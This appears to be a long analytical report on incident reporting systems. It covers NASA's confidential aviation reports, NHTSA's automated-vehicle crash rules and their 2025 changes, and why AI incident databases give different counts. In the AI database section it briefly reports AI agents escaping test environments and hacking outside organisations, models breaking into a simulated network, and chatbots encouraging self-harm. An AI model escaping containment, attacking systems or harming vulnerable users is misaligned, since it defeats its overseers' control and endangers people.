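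### Reports that nobody had to make

The best argument for keeping some reports confidential comes from aviation. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the TWA crew.

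The FAA set up a reporting scheme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA, which has no power to punish them, to collect the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 and accepts reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and anyone else who sees a safety problem.

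The reporter's name and contact details go on a strip at the top of the form. NASA's analysts may call the reporter to clarify what happened. They then stamp the strip with the date and return it, keeping no copy. Before adding a report to the public database, they also remove the names of people and companies and make details such as the exact date and time less specific. The description of the event remains, often in the reporter's own words.

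FAA rules forbid the agency from using these reports to punish anyone, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. The FAA may still learn of a violation from another source, such as radar, and record it against the pilot. But it will waive the fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime, accident or lack of competence, the pilot has had no violation in the previous five years, and the pilot can prove, with the stamped strip, that the report was sent to NASA within ten days.

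A pilot who strays 400 feet from the assigned altitude and hits nothing has good reason to keep quiet, so the FAA gives up some penalties in exchange for information about near misses and hazards. This protection encourages pilots to explain what went wrong, including things radar can't show, such as fatigue or a confusing instruction. Accidents still go to investigators under separate rules, so confidentiality doesn't reduce the accident total.

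NASA warns users of the database not to treat its counts as rates. Reporting is voluntary, and people may be more likely to report a mistake if they think someone else noticed it, because they then need protection more. NASA doesn't verify most reports, and only some of them enter the public database. In its guidance, NASA treats the number of reports of a given kind of event as the minimum number that occurred.

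Suppose pilots make 1,000 altitude errors in a year and report a tenth of them. The next year they make 900, but an airline campaign persuades them to report a fifth. Reports rise from 100 to 180 while errors fall by a tenth. The FDA similarly warns that its device reports can increase simply because a problem has been in the news.

### When secrecy adds information

Promising secrecy adds to public information if people would otherwise stay silent and only the reporter's identity is kept secret. NASA's system meets both conditions. Alternative Summary Reporting met neither, because manufacturers already had a legal duty to report and the programme kept the events themselves out of public view. The programme saved reviewers time, but the current one does so with public summaries, so the secrecy was unnecessary.

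The drone strikes are a less clear case. Publishing the intelligence behind a strike could expose an informant, and the CIA may have secrets that the armed forces don't. But the Pentagon can publish the date, place and death toll of air strikes in Yemen, so it is hard to argue that such details must always stay secret. If the government published them, outside groups could at least see which strikes they and the government disagree about.

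Even useful confidentiality makes reports harder to verify. NASA removes most of the details that let a reporter trace Major Davius's death, so outsiders can seldom check its reports against other records. Voluntary reports also can't replace compulsory ones. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, found that voluntary reporting in healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that researchers couldn't compare. They recommend that governments require reports of certain AI incidents and also accept voluntary reports and reports from the public. A regulator that runs both systems would need to publish separate totals, since a rise in compulsory reports may mean more harm, but people may file more voluntary reports only because they trust the system more.

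## Which automated-vehicle crashes enter the US record?

Since June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, has required carmakers, software developers and fleet operators to report certain crashes involving automated driving. Its *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) applies only to the companies it lists, which numbered 106 by 2026. NHTSA publishes the reports every month and uses them to look for defects and decide which crashes to investigate. It has also changed which crashes must be reported, most of all in June 2025, so a crash that was reportable in May 2025 might not have been in July.

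### Two classes and a 30-second test

The order covers two classes of automation. An automated driving system (ADS), such as the one in a robotaxi, can do all the driving in at least some conditions. A Level 2 driver assistance system can steer and control speed at the same time, but the driver must pay attention throughout. Millions of privately owned cars have Level 2 systems. Companies must report many more kinds of crashes for ADS than for Level 2 systems, because an ADS takes over all the driving.

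A crash is any physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The automated vehicle doesn't have to touch anything. If a robotaxi brakes suddenly and two cars behind it collide, its operator may have to report the crash. Near misses don't count, and in 2026 NHTSA declined to add them because of the extra work for companies.

The system must also have been engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of it. Without this window, the record would omit crashes in which the system handed control back to the driver one second before impact. In its renewal notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), NHTSA explained that the 30 seconds allow for the time it takes to hand over control and for "mode confusion", when a driver is unsure whether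 the car is driving itself.

In the 30-second window, a car at 65 miles per hour travels more than half a mile, so the record includes some crashes in which a human had been driving for a while. A crash can therefore be in the record even if the automation did not cause it. The test widened further in 2023, as Walters and Watkins (2023) told their law firm's clients in *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*, and "engaged" now includes a failed attempt to switch the system on.

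NHTSA has kept the 30-second figure partly because changing it would make reports harder to compare with those from earlier years. That is a good reason, but it counts equally against the changes NHTSA made in 2025.

### Three versions of the order

NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) moved reporting to a new website in August 2021 without changing which crashes counted. The next two amendments matter more. The *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) took effect on 15 May 2023, and the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on 16 June 2025. In the table, a "vulnerable road user" is anyone not in a vehicle with more than three wheels, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist.

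| | 2021 | 2023 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 crashes covered | Death, trip to hospital, airbag deployment, tow-away, or a vulnerable road user involved | Same | Death, trip to hospital, airbag deployment, or a vulnerable road user struck |
| ADS crashes covered | All | All | Same as Level 2, plus tow-aways and crashes that meet a damage test |
| Damage cutoff | None | None | $1,000 for minor ADS crashes, with two exceptions |
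| Deadline for more serious crashes | One day, with an update on day ten | One day, with an update on day ten; five days if there was only a tow-away or airbag deployment | Five days |
| Deadline for other ADS crashes | 15th of the next month | Same | Same |
| Crash involving several reporting companies | No explicit rule on duplicates | Each must report, even if another already has | One report is enough, unless another company has materially different information |
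| What a company may ask to keep confidential | System version, whether the vehicle was in conditions it was designed for, and the narrative | Same | Same, but only the name of the version |

The 2025 order made four changes to what enters the record, two of which concern tow-aways and vulnerable road users. A tow-away is now a reason to report only "if the crash involved a subject vehicle equipped with an ADS", so a tow-away alone no longer makes a Level 2 crash reportable. The order also replaced the involvement of a vulnerable road user with the "strike of a vulnerable road user", so a cyclist who influenced the driving without being hit is no longer a reason to report.

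The third change was the damage test, under which a minor ADS crash now counts if the damage "is reasonably expected to exceed $1,000". Below that figure, it counts only if the automated vehicle "was the only vehicle involved in the crash" or "struck another vehicle or object". As with the military's cost cutoffs, rising repair prices will gradually put more minor crashes above $1,000. Finally, when several companies share responsibility for a vehicle, "only one of the reporting entities needs to report the incident", unless they have materially different information about it.

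The damage test excludes some crashes that cause minor injuries. Suppose another car bumps a stationary robotaxi, causing $800 of damage, and the passenger has a sore neck but doesn't go to hospital. That crash was covered by earlier versions of the order but not by the 2025 version. In its renewal notice, NHTSA gives "an injury" as an example of what still makes such a crash reportable, which is broader than the order's wording.

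### Five crashes

The following crashes are invented. The automation was engaged at impact in all but the third, and nobody was hurt unless noted.

| Crash | 2021 | 2023 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A Level 2 car slides into a ditch. The airbags don't deploy, but the car needs a tow. | Yes, in one day | Yes, in five days | No |
| 2. A Level 2 car brakes for a swerving cyclist, and the van behind hits it. The cyclist is untouched, the damage is $3,000 and both vehicles drive away. | Yes, in one day | Yes, in one day | No |
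| 3. A driver switches off a Level 2 system and hits a lorry 20 seconds later. A passenger goes to hospital. | Yes, in one day | Yes, in one day | Yes, in five days |
| 4. A car bumps a robotaxi that is waiting at a red light. The damage is $600. | Yes, monthly | Yes, monthly | No |
| 5. A robotaxi scrapes a parked car. The damage is $600. | Yes, monthly | Yes, monthly | Yes, monthly |
| **Crashes in the record** | **5** | **5** | **2** |

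The total falls by 60 per cent although the vehicles did the same things. The drop is larger if we count reports instead of crashes. Suppose one company operates the robotaxi and another developed its software. Under the 2023 rules, both had to report crashes 4 and 5, so the five crashes produce seven reports. The ten-day updates on crashes 2 and 3 bring the number of filings to nine. Under the 2025 rules, there are two filings, unless someone learns something new.

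The 2025 rules also change what kind of crash the record contains. Under the old rules, it includes two robotaxi crashes, and the robotaxi was the striking vehicle in one of them. Only that crash remains under the new rules. The share of crashes that sent someone to hospital rises from one in five to one in two. A reader could easily conclude from these shares that automated vehicles became more dangerous after June 2025, or from the lower totals that they became safer.

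Crashes involving a death, a trip to hospital or an airbag deployment qualify under every version and for both classes. Once duplicates are removed, these crashes are the most reliable to compare before and after June 2025. They are a minority, at least for ADS. NHTSA reported that 108 of the 130 ADS crashes in its first data release caused no injuries and one caused serious injuries.

### The counts before and after June 2025

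NHTSA keeps the reports from before and after 16 June 2025 in separate files with different data fields. It had already changed the fields once, in May 2023, according to the change log in its *SGO-2021-01 Data Element Definitions*. The figures for different periods therefore don't form a single series.

| Period | What was counted | ADS | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 to July 2024 | Rows in NHTSA's raw files | 2,703 for both classes together | |
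| 2024 | Incidents counted by Mengesha and colleagues | 537 | – |
| 2025 | Incidents counted by Mengesha and colleagues | 1,021 | – |
| Yearly average expected from 2026 | First reports of a crash, NHTSA's estimate | 5,425 | 3,704 |

The first row comes from *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025), and a single crash can take up several rows in that paper's data. The last row comes from the renewal notice. NHTSA first called its Level 2 estimate high, but said in May 2026 that it was consistent with the number of reports arriving under the new rules. If so, Level 2 systems now produce more reports in a year than both classes together produced in the first three years, even though a tow-away alone no longer makes a Level 2 crash reportable. More cars now have these systems, and carmakers may also have become better at detecting crashes.

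Nobody has published an estimate of how many crashes the 2025 rules removed from the record. In its renewal papers, NHTSA calculates the hours of paperwork saved but not the number of crashes left out. The ADS count nearly doubled in 2025, so growth in driving clearly added more crashes than the new rules removed, but the increase gives little indication of how many they removed.

The ADS incident rate probably fell between 2024 and 2025, though the missing figure means it may have fallen by less than the published figures suggest. Mengesha and colleagues' estimate, given in the first section, is that it fell from about 9.4 per million miles to 5.4, but the new rules applied for 199 days of 2025. If crashes were spread evenly over the year and the rules removed a fifth of the reports from that period, the old rules would have produced about 1,150 incidents and a rate of about 6. If the rules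 removed two-fifths, those figures would be about 1,300 and 7. To account for the whole fall, the new rules would have had to remove more than three-quarters of the reports, or a little under two-thirds if two-thirds of the year's driving came after the change. Either share seems too high. The mileage behind both rates is also an estimate.

Applying the 2025 rules to older ADS reports would give a better answer. This should be possible in principle, because the old rules covered every ADS crash that the new ones do. But the $1,000 test is difficult to apply, since a report's narrative may not include the repair cost.

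*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) recodes the narratives to compare automated vehicles more fairly with human drivers. Coders first exclude filings that describe no collision, such as a suspected contact that turned out to be a pothole. They then judge whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police, because most minor contacts between human drivers go unrecorded. They must answer "unknown" when the narrative doesn't include the relevant information. These rules are sensible, but they depend on narratives that describe what happened.

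### What NHTSA warns about

Companies don't have to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles drive. NHTSA therefore publishes crash counts without adjusting for mileage, and warns on its data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, that a company with more crashes may have more vehicles covering many more miles. Some commenters on the order's 2026 renewal wanted NHTSA to collect mileage. The agency refused, saying that the order was an early-warning system and not a way to produce "apples-to-apples" scorecards, and that it could ask for mileage during an investigation. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) similarly argues that the reports are valuable for monitoring but can't support safety comparisons without a measure of exposure. NHTSA's position is reasonable for finding defects, but anyone who wants a crash rate has to look for mileage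 elsewhere.

Companies also differ in how many of their crashes they know about. An ADS usually has several cameras and sensors and can quickly send its maker detailed crash data. Many Level 2 cars record less, and the maker may hear of a crash only if the owner complains. A carmaker that detects more of its crashes can therefore appear to have a worse safety record.

Companies have also sometimes reported the wrong automation level, calling an ADS a Level 2 system or the reverse. NHTSA says it is working with them to correct this. Its charts now sort crashes by the system that was engaged, rather than the system the vehicle was equipped with. If a company doesn't know which type was engaged, the crash goes into a third file and stays out of both charts. The label has mattered more since June 2025, because a tow-away with no injury, airbag deployment or struck pedestrian now counts for an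 ADS but not for Level 2. Labelling an ADS as Level 2 could therefore keep such a crash out of the record.

NHTSA doesn't verify reports before publishing them. A company must report an alleged crash even if it disputes the allegation, and must send an update if it later learns something important. Early reports are less accurate as a result, but NHTSA wants them while the evidence is fresh. NHTSA also adds an identifier to help readers match reports of the same crash, but this can fail if details such as the vehicle identification number are missing or wrong.

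### Less paperwork, and less information

NHTSA argues that the 2025 changes reduce work for companies while focusing on the crashes that matter most for safety. It estimates that reporting will take 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, part of the reduction comes from ending requirements that added no crashes to the record, such as a monthly report from companies with nothing to report.

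The longer deadline is easy to defend. Companies had needed staff on call at weekends to meet the one-day limit, yet NHTSA often didn't follow up for several days. Most companies also contacted the agency directly after a notable crash. According to an earlier supporting statement, NHTSA had already decided in December 2021 to give companies five days to report crashes with only a tow-away or an airbag deployment. NHTSA also found that duplicate reports had little investigative value and sometimes caused confusion. Removing them should make the number of reports a better guide to the number of crashes.

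The case for dropping minor crashes is weaker. NHTSA wanted to filter out the many reports in which another vehicle hit a stationary ADS vehicle, because "fender benders" seldom gave it anything to act on. But the agency accepts that automation can contribute to a crash even when the vehicle is stationary. A robotaxi that stops for no good reason is more likely to be hit, and a series of minor crashes might reveal the problem before someone gets hurt. NHTSA will still learn of serious crashes, and of some minor ones through complaints and news reports, but it will have more trouble seeing a pattern in them.

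Consumer Reports, a non-profit that tests products, objected most to the exemption for Level 2 tow-away crashes. In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025), it argued that NHTSA should have tackled underreporting instead of cutting requirements, because many companies had "drastically underreported" crashes. It gave no figures for the underreporting.

A year later, the organisation offered better evidence in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026), which cites a National Transportation Safety Board investigation into two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system. Ford learned of the first, in San Antonio, from a social media post two weeks later, and of the second, in Philadelphia, after a month, when the investigators contacted it. Ford was collecting data from its cars to evaluate BlueCruise,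 but had not designed that programme to send crash data. Carmakers probably never hear about many less serious crashes, since Ford took a month to learn of a fatal one.

The current order makes it hard to capture crashes that companies don't hear about, because the duty to report begins only when a company has "notice" of a crash. NHTSA defines notice broadly, so a lawsuit or news story is enough. Consumer Reports wants any company that is technically able to receive data from its vehicles to have a duty to look for crashes, but NHTSA kept the existing definition.

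Consumer Reports and NHTSA also disagree about redacted narratives. A company can bracket any part of a crash description that it considers confidential business information. It must justify the request, but NHTSA withholds the text until its chief counsel has decided. Redaction doesn't change the crash count, but it stops outsiders from checking whether the crash is in the right category or would have qualified under another version of the rules. Consumer Reports accepts that trade secrets may need protection but argues that what happened on a public road should rarely count as one. NHTSA replied that federal law bars it from releasing confidential business information and said it would keep reviewing what companies had marked as confidential.

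### A permanent rule

In late 2024, Reuters reported that a transition team for the incoming Trump administration had recommended scrapping the crash-reporting order. The 2025 version instead kept the order's basic structure and eased several requirements, according to the law firm Sidley in *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*.

In March 2026, NHTSA proposed renewing its authority to collect the reports and received 14 comments, most supportive. One commenter wanted to end Level 2 reporting, but NHTSA said those reports had informed numerous investigations. In May it asked the White House budget office to approve the collection for three more years and left the reporting rules unchanged. The 2025 order runs until April 2028 unless NHTSA replaces it sooner.

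NHTSA also plans to make the order a permanent regulation, though it had not published a proposal when it announced the renewal in May. This regulation would be separate from the safety requirements the administration is developing for how automated vehicles behave on the road, which Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) described in July. A permanent reporting rule could change the criteria again. NHTSA has said it will reconsider the 30-second window as part of that work, and has asked for data on how long it should be.

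## Why do AI incident databases give different counts?

NHTSA can order companies to report their crashes, but no regulator publishes a comparable record for chatbots, deepfakes or automated decisions. People who want to know how often these go wrong mostly rely on three databases compiled from news stories and volunteers' submissions. Human editors have run the AI Incident Database (AIID) since 2020. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor sorts the news automatically. The AIAAIC Repository (short for "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies") is an independent public-interest project. The AIID recorded 362 incidents for 2025, while the OECD monitor was adding nearly that many each month around the end of that year.

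| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | AIAAIC Repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident | Alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played a part | Actual harm that an AI system's development, use or malfunction led to, directly or indirectly | A sudden event that becomes public as a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis |
| What else it lists | Issues | Hazards | Issues and controversies |
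| Where entries come from | Submissions, mostly of news articles | A service that monitors world news | Media coverage and submissions |
| Who decides | Human editors | Language models | Human reviewers |
| Total | 1,460 incidents (spring 2026) | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (spring 2026) | 1,009 incidents and 411 issues (September 2024) |
| Latest yearly figure | 362 in 2025 | About 3,900 incidents a year, at the pace of early 2026 | About 300 incidents a year, at the pace of mid-2024 |

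Only the AIID's yearly figure is an actual count for a calendar year. It comes from Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index. The chapter also gives the OECD monitor's six-month average of 326 incidents a month. AIAAIC's rate comes from two totals four months apart. Agarwal and Nene's *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) gives 905 incidents for May 2024, and their *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) gives 1,009 for that September. The AIID had 657 and 759 incidents at those times, so AIAAIC was only about a third larger. The large gap is between these two databases and the OECD's automated monitor.

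### Editors and language models

The OECD monitor starts with far more material. According to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a company called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same happening into "events". About 1,000 events a day concern AI. A small language model discards those that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. The larger model also sorts the individual articles, and the event takes the most common label among them. For example, an event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles are labelled hazards.

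The same document gives two rates for this process, around 10 incidents and hazards a day and 30 a day. The monitor's totals suggest a rate in between. They rose from about 15,355 entries on 23 May 2026 to 17,629 in mid-September and 19,660 in early December, an average of 22 a day.

AIID editors wait for someone to submit a report. By spring 2026 they had received 5,866 submissions, most of them from 123 named contributors, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Submissions were even more concentrated in May 2024, when four named people had submitted almost half of the database's incidents. With so few contributors, the database's count can change depending on how much spare time these volunteers have.

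### Near misses and warnings

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the AIID's current rules, dated 1 October 2026. It defines an incident as an event in which an AI system is implicated and somebody alleges harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment. Near harm means that the system helped to start a chain of events that could readily have caused harm, but something outside the system stopped it. A robot moving dangerously until a worker cuts its power counts as near harm, but it usually doesn't count if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, because a built-in safeguard worked as designed.

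Under the OECD's definitions a near miss should count as a hazard, but the monitor doesn't always follow this rule. On 5 December 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed an attempted romance scam in Taiwan. Someone had used AI-generated photos to ask an 81-year-old man for funeral expenses, but bank staff and police intervened and he lost nothing. The monitor's language model still labelled this an incident, with the explanation that the harm was "narrowly averted". AIID editors would probably have counted it too, but AIID's definition allows that.

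Hazards make a larger difference to the total. On the same day, the monitor listed Samsung's plan to unveil a humanoid robot and a warning by Jaan Tallinn, an investor in the AI company Anthropic, that unregulated AI could lead to human extinction. Twelve of the 20 newest entries were hazards, and most of those described warnings, plans or precautions. In spring 2026, hazards made up 37 per cent of all entries. Anyone who quotes the headline total as a number of AI incidents is therefore counting some speeches and product announcements.

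The AIID keeps risks in a separate category called issues, which covers alleged harm "that has yet to occur or be detected". A paper showing that a kind of model is vulnerable to attack counts as an issue, but it becomes an incident if attackers exploit the weakness against a real target. Forecasts and speculative scenarios normally don't qualify as incidents.

To decide whether a report describes an incident, AIID editors ask whether it identifies a specific event in which an AI system helped cause harm or credible near harm, and whether the evidence is adequate. The AI doesn't count as a cause if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. The database has no fixed severity cutoff, but it excludes ordinary inconvenience. A chatbot outage doesn't count, even if thousands of people complain, unless it has serious consequences such as interrupting emergency care.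 A legal citation that a chatbot invented counts once a lawyer files it in court, but not if the lawyer catches it in a private draft.

### Is an allegation enough?

According to the AI Incident Database (AIID), whether an event counts as an incident usually depends on whether somebody alleges that it meets the criteria. Its editors don't rule on whether each claim is true. A roundup from the AI Incident Database (2026) includes incident 1259, about allegations that a chatbot encouraged self-harm, and incident 1279, about allegedly incorrect financial guidance given to users in the United Kingdom. Editors mark uncertainty with words such as "reportedly", and they still describe wrongdoing as alleged if a company settles a lawsuit without admitting it. If later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, they may reclassify or remove the entry. A yearly count omits these qualifications,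 because an allegation and a court's finding each add one incident.

The OECD's monitor can list unproven allegations as incidents because it relies on news articles that the OECD does not verify, even though the OECD's definition sounds stricter in describing harm as something that has happened. On 4 December 2026, it listed as an incident a report that two senior US commerce officials had obstructed investigations into the smuggling of Nvidia's AI chips to China. The officials deny it. The language model's stated rationale was that the article "reports that these actions have already occurred". The entry would probably fail the AIID's test for another reason, which is that the accusation is about people and computer hardware, not anything an AI system did.

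Accepting allegations makes sense for a database meant to give early warning. If editors waited for a court or regulator to establish the facts, they would record many real harms years late and never record others. But some entries will turn out to be false, and nobody knows what share.

### Lawsuits, smog and other controversies

AIAAIC has the widest scope of the three. Its submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, invites cases "driven by or relating to" these technologies, including algorithms that aren't AI. AIAAIC says it is particularly interested in demonstrable harm and in controversies to which secrecy contributed.

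In a 2025 paper, Agarwal and Nene questioned whether some AIAAIC entries were AI incidents. Entry AIAAIC1724 is about smog from gas turbines at a data centre owned by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and AIAAIC1695 is about industrial waste from a Microsoft data centre. They argued that neither should be listed because no AI application caused the harm. They also doubted that AIAAIC1561, a lawsuit accusing OpenAI and Microsoft of infringing copyright when training their models, met the OECD's definition. In their other 2025 paper, they rejected AIAAIC1395, about scientific journals that published papers with AI-generated introductions, and blamed the authors' ethics and the journals' screening.

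Some of these judgements are disputable. The OECD's current definition covers harm that the development of an AI system causes "directly or indirectly", including environmental harm and breaches of intellectual property law. If the companies did infringe copyright to train their models, the infringement seems to fit. Even the smog might count as an indirect result of developing AI. The journal papers are harder to include unless someone can show what harm the introductions did.

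The disagreement is better evidence that the OECD's definition is hard to apply than that AIAAIC made mistakes, since AIAAIC openly collects controversies and never committed to following that definition. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) similarly notes that high-level definitions leave many details to the people who apply them. The databases' criteria also may not match the legal definitions in the EU or California.

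The AIID doesn't count an event as an incident just because an AI company was involved, so it would probably exclude the smog and the waste. It normally treats a lawsuit over an earlier event as another report about that event, which doesn't add to the incident count.

### One event or several?

AIID editors attach every report about an event to the same numbered incident. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later investigates, editors add the regulator's notice to the original entry. When a separate event involves the same AI system as a known incident and has similar causes and harm, editors can record it as a variant or as a new incident, and the total depends on which they choose. They may create a new incident if merging repeated failures would hide differences in the people, places or responses involved. They can also list a coordinated campaign as one incident and an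 important event within it as another, so the same harm may be counted twice.

The choice of unit greatly affects the count when AI produces harmful material in bulk. In late December 2025, an update to xAI's chatbot Grok let people use it to sexualise images of real women and children. TIME magazine cites an estimate of 6,700 such images an hour. At that rate, one day's images would outnumber all the incidents in the AIID by about 110 to one. Atherton and McGregor sensibly tell editors not to create an incident for every post or image in a campaign, but this means Grok's output could add as little to the count as one faulty court filing.

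The OECD monitor uses software to group reports. Each day it compares the summary of a new event with the ten most similar existing summaries, using a language model to determine whether they should be grouped. It collects further articles for only four days after an event, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to be recorded as a separate event.

Suppose a chatbot contributes to a death in March 2026, the family sues in June and the company settles in January 2027. The AIID would have one incident, dated March 2026, with three reports attached. The OECD monitor could have three entries, the last dated 2027. One real OECD entry, from 4 December 2026, describes the European Commission preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had escaped test environments and hacked outside organisations. The companies had reported those escapes earlier, but the monitor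 labelled the news of the investigation a separate incident.

Duplicates can also appear within the four days. On 4 December the monitor listed "AI and Quantum Computing Fears Trigger Bitcoin Market Crash" and "AI-Driven Cryptography Fears Trigger Bitcoin Sell-Off" as separate hazards, although both describe Bitcoin's fall below $50,000. Three more of the 20 newest entries were about responses to the same fear that AI could break widely used encryption.

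Sometimes the grouping wrongly merges separate events. On 1 December the OECD monitor put a test in the United Kingdom, in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network, in the same entry as real cyberattacks on government services in Canada. Under the AIID's rules the test would not normally count as an incident, while the Canadian attacks might.

### One question, five answers

Mengesha and colleagues tested how far these differences affect a trend. They asked in how many conversations a chatbot encourages suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or fails to discourage them, when people in the United States seek its support. They searched the AIID and the OECD monitor for matching entries from 2024 and 2025, then estimated the true number of conversations from other sources.

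| What they measured | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 relative to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Matching OECD entries | 8 | 77 | 9.6 times |
| Individual cases among the OECD entries, without duplicates | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Harmful responses as a share of all such conversations | 60% | 33% | 0.56 times |

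The last row is calculated from their estimate that people had about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Depending on the row, the problem grew almost tenfold or shrank by nearly half.

Most of the OECD entries were duplicates, lawsuits over earlier deaths, or general articles about the dangers of chatbots. Of the AIID's 12 entries for 2025, six described individual people, three reported safety tests, and three were "composite narratives" covering many cases. One of those narratives drew on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking. Because of such entries, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that the 12 together represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm, compared with two instances for the two entries in 2024.

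The estimates in the last two rows are less reliable than they look. OpenAI reported that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied that share to users of all chatbots in the United States, whom they estimated at 34 million a week in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They also used OpenAI's figures to estimate that ChatGPT responded badly 60 per cent of the time until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent for the rest of the year. The apparent improvement therefore depends on OpenAI's assessment of its own product and on the assumption that its competitors' chatbots behave the same way.

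Allowing for errors in the estimates, they gave a 59 per cent probability that use had grown while the rate of harm fell, a 32 per cent probability that the data were inconclusive, and a 10 per cent probability that both had risen. I find the comparison between the first three rows more convincing because it needs no estimates. Two databases covering the same subject and years showed increases of different sizes, and removing duplicates from one of them cut its increase by two-thirds.

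The team also consulted 42 people who work on AI risk and surveyed 44, with 29 taking part in both. Ninety per cent of those surveyed said work was needed or greatly needed to identify clear types of incident and track them over time. People who agree to such a survey are probably more interested in the subject than most, but the result helps explain why rough counts are quoted so often.

### The AI Index chart

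The best-known evidence that AI incidents are rising is a chart in the AI Index. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025) reported a record 233 incidents for 2024, 56.4 per cent more than in 2023. According to the 2026 edition, the count rose another 55 per cent to 362 in 2025, and had been below 100 a year until 2022.

Both editions use the AIID's data, so the chart counts alleged harm and near harm but leaves out issues. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) republishes the series up to 2024 but describes the database as tracking "ethical misuse of AI". The AIID also includes accidents that involve no misuse, and it includes controversies only when they involve a harmful or nearly harmful event.

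Our World in Data warns that the figures for past years keep changing. AIID editors try to date an incident by when it happened rather than when they added it, so a lawsuit filed in 2026 over an event in 2024 can raise the 2024 count. Merging duplicates or removing a discredited entry lowers it.

The 2026 edition of the AI Index compares 362 incidents in 2025 with the 233 that the previous edition reported for 2024, an increase of 55 per cent. If editors had since found another 30 incidents from 2024, the revised total would be 263 and the increase would be 38 per cent. Using the revised total would not necessarily make the comparison better, because editors would have had an extra year to find incidents from 2024. Counting each year's incidents after the same delay is fairer, provided that editors and contributors worked at the same pace both times. Readers can check this only with dated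 copies of the database.

The rise shows that more publicly documented allegations met the AIID's criteria. The kinds of incidents reported also changed. TIME found that reports of malicious use had increased eightfold since 2022, and that incidents linked to deepfake video had come to outnumber those involving autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation combined. At least some of this probably reflects a real increase in harm. But the AI Incident Database (2026) attributes the prominence of deepfake scams among its new entries to how much the press covers them. Press interest and harm may both have grown, and the chart can't separate their effects.

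The 55 per cent rise in incidents also can't show that AI has become more dangerous to use, because it doesn't account for how much people used AI. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that conversations with chatbots about self-harm tripled in a year, a much larger increase. That is only one use of AI, but if overall use grew nearly as fast, incidents per use may have fallen.

According to the OECD monitor's homepage, incidents have "actually gone down as a share of all AI news". That share doesn't measure safety, because it would fall if the media published twice as many stories about new AI products, even if the number of people harmed stayed the same. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes and finds that some are receiving more media attention relative to others and some less, which doesn't measure safety either.

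The monitor's longer-term trend is also hard to interpret because the OECD replaced its earlier machine-learning methods with language models in November 2024. The OECD has been reclassifying older entries with the new method, which should eventually make the whole series comparable. Until it finishes, differences between counts from before and after November 2024 may partly reflect the change in software.

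### What the databases are for

The people who run the databases don't claim that their counts are complete. Atherton and McGregor call the AIID a selective record of public allegations that is "weakest when treated as a complete statistical census". They expect it to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies and events reported in English. They warn researchers not to present its counts as comparative safety rates without a sound measure of exposure. The OECD calls its entries a "useful starting point" that probably covers only a subset of what happens.

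AI incident databases exist mainly to help people learn from earlier failures. A law firm deciding whether to let its staff use a chatbot can read about firms that filed invented citations, find out how the errors got through, and add a check. The firm doesn't need to know how common the problem is, and an allegation that never reaches a verdict may still be useful to it. For this purpose, missing a few incidents or listing one twice does little damage.

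This is a good defence of the AIID, whose editors state the limits plainly and had no control over how the AI Index would present their data. It is a weaker defence of the OECD monitor, because the OECD puts a trend chart on the monitor's homepage and says that the data will help to "show risk patterns" over time. It is understandable that readers treat the number of entries as a measure of risk.

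## What must developers of frontier AI models report by law?

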